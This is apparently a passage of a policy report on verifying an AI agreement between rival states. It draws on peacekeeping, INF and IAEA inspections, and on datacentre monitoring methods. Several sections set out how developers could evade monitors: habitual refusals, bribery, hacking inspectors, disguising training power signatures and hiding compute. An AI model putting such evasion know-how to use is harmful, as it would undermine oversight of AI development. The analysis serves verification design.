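The same figures show that a single refusal proves little. About 19 out of 20 restrictions were not linked to any recorded government attack. A rival that treated every refusal as proof of cheating would nearly always be wrong, and a pact between AI developers could collapse over a fault as minor as a broken badge reader.

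How strongly a refusal suggests cheating depends mainly on how often honest developers refuse visits. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a developer is hiding a forbidden training run, and that developers hiding one refuse 20% of monitors' visits. If honest developers refuse only 1% of visits, one refusal raises the chance that this developer is cheating from 2% to 29%. If honest developers refuse 10% of visits, it raises the chance only to 4%.

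A developer that plans to cheat next year has a reason to refuse monitors access often this year, while it still has nothing to hide, so that its rival will be used to refusals by the time it starts a forbidden training run. Eritrea may not have intended this effect, but nobody can learn anything from one more refusal when a host already turns peacekeepers away ten times a day.

To keep refusals rare, negotiators might allow each site two unexplained refusals a year. After any further refusal, the host would have to offer another way to check the same point within a day or two. Monitors could also choose some visits by lottery, so that they asked to see rooms where they expected a refusal as well as rooms where they expected no trouble. Peacekeepers often avoid making requests they expect to be refused. If a developer opened nine randomly chosen rooms but kept refusing the tenth, its rival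 would know which room to look into.

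## Would monitors be safe, and does danger weaken their work?

A host that doesn't want to refuse monitors access can try to frighten them instead, and armed groups can attack them. According to the United Nations' *Fatalities by Year* (2026), 4,495 people died while serving in peacekeeping and some related missions between 1948 and March 2026. Most died of illness or in accidents. UN Peacekeeping's *Fatalities by Year, Incident Type, Appointment Type* (2025) attributes 1,143 of the deaths up to the end of 2025, about a quarter, to what the UN calls malicious acts.

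Only 32 of those 1,143 were military observers, the peacekeepers who most resemble AI monitors. The true number is probably slightly higher, because the table lists four people killed in 1948 as ordinary military staff, although the UN's military personnel at that time were observers.

### Where the danger is

Attackers killed 12 peacekeepers in 2025, according to the UN staff union's count in the United Nations' *At Least 21 Peacekeeping, Associated Personnel Killed in Malicious Attacks during 2025*. Six belonged to the mission in Abyei, an area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, and died when drones hit a UN logistics base in Kadugli, Sudan. The missions in Congo and the Central African Republic lost three each. Based on staff numbers from Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn (2026), in *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*, that is about 2 deaths per 1,000 staff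 in Abyei, 0.3 in Congo and 0.2 in the Central African Republic. The two oldest observer missions, in the Middle East and Kashmir, lost nobody to attacks that year, but together they have fewer than 300 international staff.

The UN mission in Mali was the deadliest. Attackers had killed 175 of its members by the time it ended in 2023, according to InDepthNews' *UN peacekeepers and associated personnel killed in 2024*. Its closure partly explains why deaths from attacks across all missions fell from 33 in 2022 to 7 in 2023. The International Peace Institute (2016) found that deaths from attacks also fell in the years up to 2015, both in total and relative to the number of people deployed. The risk therefore varies much more between missions than between decades.

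Danger can also rise suddenly when a war restarts around a mission. The National's *Serbian Unifil peacekeeper killed in mortar attack on base in southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that seven UN peacekeepers had died in Lebanon in the four months after fighting began on 2 March. Annahar's *UNIFIL peacekeepers caught in the line of fire* describes a roadside bomb that killed two members of a supply patrol and a shell that killed another peacekeeper at his base. A preliminary UN investigation pointed to an Israeli tank in one of the deaths.

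### Why people attack or threaten peacekeepers

In Challenges Forum's *UN Peacekeepers' Safety and Security* (2022), the political scientist Sara Lindberg Bromley reviews studies that found peacekeepers face more danger where rebels are strong compared with the government, and especially where the balance of power is shifting. One of them, *Offsetting Losses* (2016), which she wrote with Hanne Fjelde and Lisa Hultman, used monthly records of attacks on peacekeepers in sub-Saharan Africa from 1989 to 2009. It found that rebels were more likely to attack after suffering losses on the battlefield. The three researchers argue that a group that is losing the war attacks peacekeepers to try to recover some bargaining power, which fits the timing of the attacks, although timing can't prove the motive.

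Neither the United States nor China is likely to shoot at inspectors to improve its bargaining position. But a government falling behind under an AI agreement might have a similar reason to make the monitors' work unpleasant, in the hope of renegotiating.

Intimidation is also much easier than violence. *Here's what can undermine peacekeeping missions* (Duursma, 2018) summarises a study of Darfur, in western Sudan, that Duursma published in full in 2019. He used reports that UN analysts had compiled between January 2008 and April 2009. Armed groups and government forces obstructed and intimidated peacekeepers more in localities with more violence against civilians. The pattern held when he controlled for the presence of peacekeepers, armed clashes, disputed territory, mountains and major towns. The study covers a single region for fifteen months, but its result is consistent with Rahn's later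 finding that governments restrict access after killing civilians.

In January 2011, about 200 Sudanese soldiers surrounded a UN base near Shangil Tobay. Their commander threatened to burn down the base if the peacekeepers kept trying to stop his men from searching a displaced persons' camp. Duursma argues that such threats can work as well as an attack, with fewer political and military drawbacks. He also treats obstruction as indirect evidence that peacekeepers are effective, since nobody would otherwise bother to obstruct them. This is only partly convincing, because a government might also harass observers who merely embarrass it.

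### What danger does to a mission

Peacekeepers under threat tend to stay on their bases. Challenges Forum describes missions that restricted movement and gathered their people in a few heavily fortified compounds. In Mali in mid-2016, people inside the mission said that fixed protection duties left only 300 to 400 of its 11,000 troops free for other operations.

Staying on base can then make a mission less safe, because peacekeepers lose contact with people who might warn them of an attack. *Buying hearts and minds, securing blue helmets* (2026), a study of four African missions, found that attacks on peacekeepers fell in districts where the missions had paid for more small local projects. It argues that grateful residents passed on more information. AI monitors are unlikely to need warnings of an ambush, but they would also learn less if they travelled everywhere under guard, because few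 employees would talk informally to a foreign inspector with a bodyguard.

*Peacekeeper Fatalities and Force Commitments to UN Operations* (Levin, 2021), which studied missions from 1990 to 2011, also found that countries generally sent fewer people after peacekeepers died. Wealthy countries made larger cuts than poor ones. *A price for peace* (Oestman, 2021), which examined 41 missions between 1990 and 2015, found that countries were more willing to stay after losing troops if they bordered the conflict or received foreign aid in return for their troops. Other contributors tended to withdraw people even when the dead came from elsewhere. However, Oestman cites an earlier study that found no such effect among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Shannon, who studied payments to UN missions from 1990 to 2023, found some evidence that casualties also discourage governments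 from paying their share.

Some missions close for reasons other than casualties. The Security Council decided in August 2025 to end the mission in Lebanon, months before the deaths of 2026. Researchers know less about how attacks affect a mission's results than about how they affect its size. *Peacekeepers' risk-exposure*, Uppsala University's description of a research project that ran until 2025, says the effect on missions is poorly understood.

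The findings on contributors are worrying for AI because the people best able to judge a computing cluster mostly come from rich countries and have other jobs to go to, so a mission could shrink after just one monitor was arrested. Werner, who commanded the Americans serving in UN peacekeeping missions, writes in *Balancing Risk* (2024) that the United States and the UN tolerate vastly different levels of risk.

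### The murder of Folke Bernadotte

The first UN mission lost its most senior figure, Count Folke Bernadotte, within four months. Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat, was the UN's mediator in Palestine, and the truce observers worked under him. On 17 September 1948 gunmen in a jeep blocked his unarmed convoy in Jerusalem and killed him and André Sérot, a French colonel and UN observer sitting beside him. The killers belonged to Lehi, a Zionist militant group that regarded Bernadotte's peace proposals as a threat to the new state of Israel. No court ever convicted anyone of the killings.

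Being unarmed didn't protect Bernadotte, but an armed guard might not have saved him either. Lehi objected to his proposals, including those on who should control Jerusalem. An AI monitor who only reports whether a training run exceeded a cap gives extremists less to object to than a mediator who redraws a border, although Sérot was killed alongside Bernadotte without having proposed anything.

After Bernadotte's murder, his deputy, Ralph Bunche, took over the mission and negotiated armistices between Israel and four of its neighbours in 1949. The UN also asked the International Court of Justice whether it could claim compensation from a state for harm to its staff. The court said in 1949 that it could, and Israel paid the following year. An AI inspectorate's founding agreement could give it the same right, although compensation would be a weak deterrent to a government that can afford a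 frontier datacentre.

### Living at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

The closest precedent for technical monitors at a contested industrial site is the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, which Russian troops seized in March 2022. That September the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, sent a team across the front line and left a few experts to live at the plant. Successive teams have maintained this presence.

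The experts could inspect equipment, talk to operators and report what they saw and heard, often within a day. They recorded nearby explosions, power supply failures and, in July 2023, mines along the edge of the site. Ukraine said that summer that Russian forces had put explosives on reactor roofs, but the plant's Russian managers took about a month to let the experts onto two of the six roofs, where they found no explosives. After drones struck the plant in April 2024, the experts confirmed the damage, but the agency did not say who had launched the drones.

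Replacing the team was itself dangerous. Poor security delayed one changeover by almost a month in early 2023. During another, in December 2024, a drone hit and badly damaged one of the agency's vehicles, although nobody was hurt. Early in 2025, after fighting had again blocked the usual route, the replacements travelled through Russian-held territory. The route monitors take can favour one side in a territorial dispute, and Ukraine protested that this one violated its sovereignty.

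The experts' presence didn't return the plant to Ukraine, stop attacks near it or prevent power cuts. In autumn 2025 the plant lost all outside power for a month and relied on diesel generators to cool its fuel. The agency then helped arrange local truces so that workers could repair the power lines. Fortna's observers do much the same when they calm particular incidents without ending the conflict. No major release of radiation has occurred, but the monitors can't take all the credit, because the operators had shut the reactors down and both armies had their own reasons to avoid a disaster.

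Monitors at an AI datacentre would have less evidence to work with, because they could not hear a forbidden training run from behind a locked door as they could an explosion.

### Arrest on spying charges

AI monitors in the United States or China would rarely face mortars, but they could face prison. Their job would be to learn things about a rival's most valuable technology, and a prosecutor could easily describe that as espionage. (Some inspectors really have spied, which makes the accusation more believable.)

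Recent cases show that people who work for international organisations can be detained or imprisoned. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, held 69 UN staff at the end of 2025, some of them since 2021, according to the United Nations. In September 2022 a court in Russian-occupied Luhansk sentenced two Ukrainians who had worked for the OSCE's monitoring mission to 13 years in prison for treason. China detained two Canadians in December 2018, days after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at America's request, and released them almost three years later when she went home. Neither Canadian worked as a monitor, but their case suggests that an inspector could be imprisoned over an unrelated dispute.

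Immunity is the usual protection. Under a 1946 convention, experts on UN missions are immune from arrest, and governments may not search or seize their official papers. The American and Soviet missile inspectors had similar protection. A host that suspects an inspector with immunity can send the inspector home but can't put them on trial. This is reasonable for the host too, because its own inspectors rely on the same immunity abroad. But immunity offers little protection when the captor needs nothing from the other side, as with the Houthis' prisoners.

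Drivers, interpreters and other local staff are most at risk. They can't leave the country as easily as international monitors, and their own government may regard them as traitors. An AI monitoring mission would be safer if it hired as few local people as possible for sensitive work, though it would lose their knowledge of the language and the site.

### Hacking and bribery

A host could learn more by spying on the monitors than by arresting them, and its control of the building's walls, power and network would make spying easier. If it read their draft findings, it would know which discrepancies they had noticed and could prepare an explanation, or remove evidence, before they asked. It could also feed false images to a monitoring camera.

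Outside governments would also have reason to target the monitors, whose laptops might hold the secrets of several developers. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers with wireless hacking equipment in a car parked beside the headquarters of the international chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. If thieves took a developer's secrets from an AI inspectorate, the developer would have good grounds for refusing to show the inspectorate any more. The monitors could reduce this risk by sending out only short conclusions and leaving raw data on the developer's premises, in a safe that opens only with both the monitors' key and the developer's.

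Neither side will trust equipment that the other has supplied. One remedy is for monitors to bring two identical devices, let the host choose one to take apart, and use the other. The host can check for hidden transmitters, while the monitors keep a device that the host has never opened.

Bribery may be the cheapest way to undermine the monitors. They would probably earn far less than the engineers they watch, and a developer could hint at a job instead of offering cash. Barring monitors from working for an inspected company for several years afterwards would help, but it would also make recruitment harder. Pairing monitors from different countries would help more. If a developer had a 5% chance of corrupting any one monitor, it would have only a 0.25% chance of corrupting both members of a pair, provided their decisions were independent. Their decisions become less independent if they befriend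 each other during long postings, so the mission should change the pairs often.

### Datacentres as targets

Armies have already struck datacentres. Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian missile attack targeted a Ukrainian government datacentre. Amazon reported that in March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, drones hit two of its datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

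These attacks complicate the idea of starting with monitors in third countries. A datacentre in the Gulf is easier to attack than one in the United States or China, where a strike would risk nuclear war. A monitor in the Gulf would be in danger mainly from missiles aimed at the chips.

Monitors from the rival state could offer a datacentre some protection, since their own government would hesitate to bomb them. But that government could withdraw them before attacking, so an evacuation would be alarming. In March 1999 international monitors left Kosovo, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia four days later. In February 2022 the United States pulled its citizens out of the OSCE mission in Ukraine less than two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion. The Americans in Ukraine were leaving because of another country's attack, but a Chinese official who saw American inspectors leave Shanghai couldn't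 be sure that the United States wasn't planning its own.

A multinational mission can continue after some countries withdraw their staff. The OSCE monitors from other countries stayed in Ukraine after the Americans left, and kept reporting until the invasion. An AI mission could keep enough neutral staff at each site to carry on without either rival's citizens. It could also agree in advance which events would trigger an evacuation, such as a fire, an epidemic or the closure of the nearest airport, so that leaving for one of those reasons would need little explanation. In a political crisis, both rivals could withdraw their people on the same day and leave the sealed cameras running. If a government withdrew its inspectors outside these arrangements, the other side would still be alarmed, probably with good reason.

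## What does the record of weapons inspectors show?

Great powers have rarely hosted peacekeepers, but in July 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other station inspectors beside a missile plant, and the inspectors stayed for thirteen years. This is the closest precedent for stationing monitors at a rival's leading AI developer.

### At the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The hardest place to check was the missile plant at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, describes the problem (Harahan 1993, chapter "INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections").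 The two missiles had similar first stages, travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but the measurement that distinguished them was the length of the second stage, which differed by 20 centimetres.

Up to 30 American inspectors could watch the plant's exits day and night and patrol its fence, but they could not enter the plant. They could weigh and measure any vehicle that left. If a vehicle was big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, they could X-ray the missile inside its canister to measure the stages. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside.

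Eight openings a year were likely to expose large-scale cheating, but not a single disguised missile. If 40 missiles left in a year and ten were SS-20s in disguise, eight random openings would have had a 92% chance of exposing at least one. If only one was in disguise, the chance would have been 20%. One extra missile hardly mattered to a superpower with thousands of warheads, but one forbidden training run might matter a great deal, so random checks would protect an AI agreement less well.

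The inspectors had little chance to discover anything privately in their daily work. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, from the same official history, describes them walking the 4.7-kilometre perimeter in pairs. Soviet escorts with interpreters attended every measurement, and each side kept an original of the monthly report. The Americans lived in a compound of about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day ahead to leave it, and the Soviets often refused.

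The Soviet inspectors went to a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile until 1987. They had much less to find there than the American inspectors had at Votkinsk, and at first they checked the cargo with a measuring tape. But their presence gave each government a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. The American commanders from Votkinsk often flew to Utah to check on the Soviet inspectors, because Soviet officials kept raising the subject.

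### The quarrel over the X-ray machine

The American government considered the CargoScan X-ray scanner essential, but the inspectors had to work without it for almost 21 months. Engineers finished installing it in January 1990. Soviet officials then objected to the storage of its magnetic tapes, its operating procedures and its radiation safety.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to park it in a building inside the American compound while their governments talked. On 9 March the Soviets announced they were taking it away. The American commander declared a breach of the treaty, had photographs taken and asked to see inside the canister, which the Soviets then opened. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection.

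The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scanner, and it was working by the end of March. Smaller disputes had usually gone from the site commanders to a joint commission in Geneva, which had been meeting since the treaty came into force.

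The inspectors' other rights helped to contain the dispute. While the diplomats argued, the inspectors had no scanner, but they could still measure railcars and demand to see inside a canister. An AI agreement could likewise give monitors two or three ways to check the same claim. It would also need equipment that both sides had approved before the agreement began, because developers might replace their models several times in 21 months.

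### What inspectors at one gate could miss

INF monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, as Washington File's *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000) had announced. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty, START, while Russia chose not to use its matching right, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes the American review of that violation in 2017, and the treaty collapsed two years later. Even if INF monitoring had continued, a team at the Votkinsk gate would probably have missed a cruise missile, because the plant assembled ballistic missiles.

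The good record at the two plants is also only weak evidence that the inspectors caused compliance, because both governments had already decided to scrap these missiles.

The approach would suit a limit on AI chips better than a limit on AI models. Chips arrive by truck, so inspectors at a datacentre's gate could count them in and out. They could miss a model, because it can be sent out over a cable or used inside the datacentre, whereas a missile has to leave the factory to be of use.

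### Why rivals seldom allow inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom limit their weapons when arms races cost both sides so much. They think fear of cheating is only part of the answer, because a state can calm that fear by letting inspectors see more. But inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see things that would help their own side win an arms race or a war. Sometimes no level of inspection can reassure one side without endangering the other.

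In the simple game between two developers, monitors had to catch at least half of all cheats. Coe and Vaynman's argument adds an upper limit. Suppose a developer that openly quits the pact gets 1 from racing, plus the value of any secrets its monitors have learned. If monitors thorough enough to catch every cheat would learn secrets worth 5, and less thorough monitors would learn proportionally less, the condition for staying in the pact is:

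3 ≥ 1 + 5p

The developer will stay in the agreement only if p, the share of cheats that monitors catch, is at most 0.4. But cheating is worthwhile unless p is at least 0.5, so no level of monitoring both keeps the developer in and deters cheating. If thorough monitoring revealed secrets worth only 2.5, any value of p from 0.5 to 0.8 would meet both conditions. Negotiators can make an agreement workable by making inspection less revealing, even if it catches no more cheats.

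Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In the game between developers, by contrast, no detection rate is high enough to sustain a deal once a cheater's head start is valuable enough. The results differ partly because Coe and Vaynman let the monitoring state reward compliance with concessions. The United States and China may be willing to make few concessions over AI.

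The trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity is hard to recognise and when other secrets lie nearby. Plants that make nuclear material are large and few, but turning that material into a weapon can happen at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) make a similar argument about technologies with both civilian and military uses. By these standards, counting chips in a commercial datacentre is a fairly easy case, and watching researchers in a laboratory that also does military work is about the hardest.

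A state may resist inspection to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how small its military stocks were. Its ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise of protection. An AI developer that is further behind than its government admits would have a similar reason to keep monitors out.

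The amount of monitoring a pact needs also depends on how strict its limit is. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less when both sides already have many. A pact that capped AI training at a level both sides had already reached might similarly need less intrusive monitoring than a ban on powerful models.

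### How the INF negotiators reduced the risk

The INF negotiations fit this theory well. From 1980 to 1983 the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have gained access to secret American factories. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

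In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed continuous access to one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing a permitted missile's technical details. They knew this arrangement would miss some violations. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty became possible because both sides now thought inspection was safe enough.

The new procedures probably helped, but Soviet politics changed at the same time. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and Coe and Vaynman say Soviet leaders decided their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Better inspection methods might have achieved little under the previous leaders. An AI agreement might also need leaders willing to overrule the people guarding the secrets.

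### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Scott Ritter, a lieutenant on the first American team at Votkinsk, became one of UNSCOM's chief inspectors. He resigned in 1998 and later accused his own government of using the inspections to spy.

Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq relies largely on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. Throughout the inspections, the United States was trying to overthrow Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had good reason to enter Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but anyone who went in could learn how his guards protected him. The security office that concealed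 Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard.

Almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003.

The United States had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But Coe and Vaynman overstate their case when they say the war would have been avoided without the trade-off. The American government also wanted Saddam out of power, and inspectors could not have settled that dispute by finding no weapons.

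UNSCOM is more useful as a warning about neutral monitors. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could report only whether a state complied and keep everything else secret, which would solve the problem if both sides trusted it. UNSCOM worked for the United Nations, but American intelligence infiltrated it anyway. Governments lent it staff and expertise, and an AI inspectorate would probably have to borrow engineers from the few countries it inspected. It could at least let each host reject individual inspectors, as the INF Treaty did, and require inspectors from any one country to work alongside inspectors from others.

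### Managed access

The usual compromise is managed access, which lets inspectors check a specific claim while the host shields unrelated secrets. The scanner at Votkinsk, for example, measured a missile's stages without opening the missile. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned chemical weapons in 1997, has fuller rules for inspections that one state demands of another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to substances the treaty covers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. If it closes something off, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

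A developer could similarly cover its whiteboards, replace project names with numbers and let monitors pick which machines to examine. Engineers are also working on ways to check a computation without revealing it.

Managed access takes time to negotiate, and a cheating host can use that time to destroy evidence. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a host can take up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into a disputed site. Traces of nerve agent may survive that many days of cleaning, but an operator could delete a training log in seconds. AI monitors would therefore need the power to have records frozen and copied into a sealed safe before negotiating which ones they could read.

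### A design drawn from 33 treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared inspections across treaties. They found that under two-party treaties, rival states usually inspect each other, as at Votkinsk, while larger treaties more often use an international institution. They also found that these institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from rival states did. IAEA nuclear inspectors, for example, rely on cameras and seals between visits.

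Treaties between two states more often protected each side's own spying. All ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and sensors, and all seven bans on concealment, were in such treaties. A pact between the United States and China could easily copy these clauses by forbidding either side to disguise its datacentres or hide their power lines.

For an AI treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate with three layers:

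- **A monitoring network** would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports, use of cloud services and whatever operators volunteered.
- **On-site inspections** would follow up anomalies and requests from member states, alongside routine visits to the most important sites.
- **Automatic challenges** would send inspectors whenever computing data crossed an agreed threshold, so that no government had to accuse another.

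They add three cautions. An inspectorate would struggle to match developers' salaries, and the chemical weapons inspectorate already loses experienced people because it limits them to seven years' service. Its 1997 rules still largely work, but AI changes so much in 6 to 24 months that AI inspectors would have to keep revising theirs. AI inspectors might also have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. This last contrast is a little overstated, since chemical inspectors also visit factories that make phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics. They can manage partly because the treaty specifies which chemicals and quantities to look for, which is another reason to write AI limits in numbers.

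The data describe how negotiators designed treaties but don't measure how well the treaties worked. A mechanism counts the same whether its inspectors caught every violation or never carried out an inspection. The 99 mechanisms also come from only 33 treaties, and negotiators often copy earlier texts. The patterns therefore show what states have been willing to sign, but they don't show what would make an AI treaty succeed.

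### The inspections nobody asks for

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at sites it never declared, though none has ever done so. The host has no right to refuse, and inspectors need to give only twelve hours' notice before they arrive.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say states are reluctant to demand inspections when the suspect has a great-power patron. Syria, which Russia supported, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Western governments kept accusing it of chemical attacks but never demanded a challenge inspection. Russia couldn't easily have blocked one, because blocking requires the votes of three quarters of the treaty's executive council. The accusers probably also worried about revealing how they knew where to look, inspectors finding nothing, and sending inspectors into a war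 zone.

The threat of a challenge inspection may also have deterred some cheating without anyone requesting one. Nobody can tell how much, because there would be no requests on record whether the threat had deterred all cheating or everyone was afraid to make one.

States used their INF inspection rights far more freely. The United States carried out 540 INF inspections and the other parties 311, according to the US State Department's International Information Programs. These inspections were easier to request because they covered sites and procedures the parties had already agreed on, and requesting one involved no accusation.

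For AI, the lesson is to make short-notice inspections routine. Each government might be allowed to request a dozen a year without giving a reason, and any unused requests would expire at the end of the year. Automatic triggers would also help make inspections routine. If a trigger wrongly flagged 1% of 300 datacentres each month, inspectors would make about three needless visits a month. These would be a nuisance, but everyone would learn from them that a visit isn't an accusation. A careful cheat could still stay just below the trigger's threshold, so governments would also need the inspections they request themselves, though neither method would find a site that nobody suspected.

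### Locked out of Iran

Iran has a legal duty to admit IAEA inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 12 June 2025 it told the agency about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States later joined. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency admits it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

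Inspectors have regained and lost access since then. *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material* (Ahmadova, 2025) reports that Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in September 2025, and that by November inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged sites. Another war began in February 2026. In June, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (Reuters, 2026) reported that inspections would go ahead after Iran and the United States signed an outline agreement to end the war. But *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the agency's November meeting were at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

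Iran and the Western powers blame each other for the lack of inspections. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency said holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of the attacked sites as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). The United States and three European powers reply that no technical obstacle remains. The bombing ended the inspections, but it doesn't explain why the sites are still closed a year and a half later. Iran may be hiding something, or it may fear that inspectors' reports would help an enemy choose its next targets. Coe and Vaynman noted in 2019 that inspections of Iranian military bases could give the United States information for a future attack.

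Inspectors will not easily recover the knowledge they lost during the gap. Their last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is. If inspectors returned now, they would have to reconstruct eighteen months of uranium movements from Iran's own account.

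AI monitors could lose track much faster. A datacentre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would need less than two weeks to match the largest training runs of 2024. After a longer gap, monitors couldn't tell what the chips had done by recounting them. An agreement could require a host to account for every unmonitored hour before it resumed large training runs, and to keep sealed logs running whenever monitors were away.

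Iran's experience may also discourage other states from declaring sensitive sites. A government could conclude that a declared site is a target, even though the bombers probably didn't need inspectors to find Iran's main enrichment plants, which had been public knowledge for years. India and Pakistan have a partial remedy. They promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several military crises. The United States and China could make the same promise about every datacentre they opened to monitors.

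## What could monitors see at an AI site, and how quickly?

The inspectors at Votkinsk could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by a 20-centimetre difference in length. Monitors at a datacentre would have no such visible difference to look for, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one processing customers' queries. They would have to work out what the chips were doing from inventories, instruments and records.

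*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states can't verify rules about datacentre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart argue that, until then, governments could make up for much of the missing technology by letting inspectors in.

### Counting and filming the chips

The operator would start by declaring every chip, with its serial number and location. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests confidential hardware inventories modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to require such lists. The United States and China could get round this by signing a treaty that requires inventories from both.

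Monitors would then compare the list with the chips in the racks. They could check a random sample of serial numbers rather than every one. If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. Cameras and seals would then show whether anyone later removed chips.

All of this works now. It lets monitors verify how much computing power is on the site and that it stays there, but not how it is used. It also reveals the number and type of chips, which a rival could use to estimate how large a model the developer can train.

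Physical access can make up for features that chips don't yet have. Servers in known places could in principle verify roughly where a chip is by timing its replies, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart expect that this method would need more secure chips. A camera pointed at the rack can show where the chip is without relying on the chip's own security.

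Monitors could replace other features in the same way. They could put a meter on the power cable instead of relying on the chip's own record of its activity. If they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, they could have the operator switch the chips off and check that they stayed off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) includes this option in its survey of enforcement methods. Using monitors is more intrusive, because a chip that reported its own location would not require foreigners in the building.

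### Metering the power

When a large model is being trained, its chips compute at high power and then use less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulations to test whether a meter on a datacentre's main supply could detect this pattern. Five minutes of data was enough to identify at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

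They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle worked well. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of metering still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, the operator also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model.

Nobody has tested the method on a real site with thousands of chips. Other computing work with a similar cycle would also trigger it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

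A power meter is worse at measuring how much computing took place. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the data, the number format and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers measured the A100, an older Nvidia chip, and found that an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity while using no more energy than honest work might. With added restrictions, including that the verifier could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the most an operator could hide fell to about 6%.

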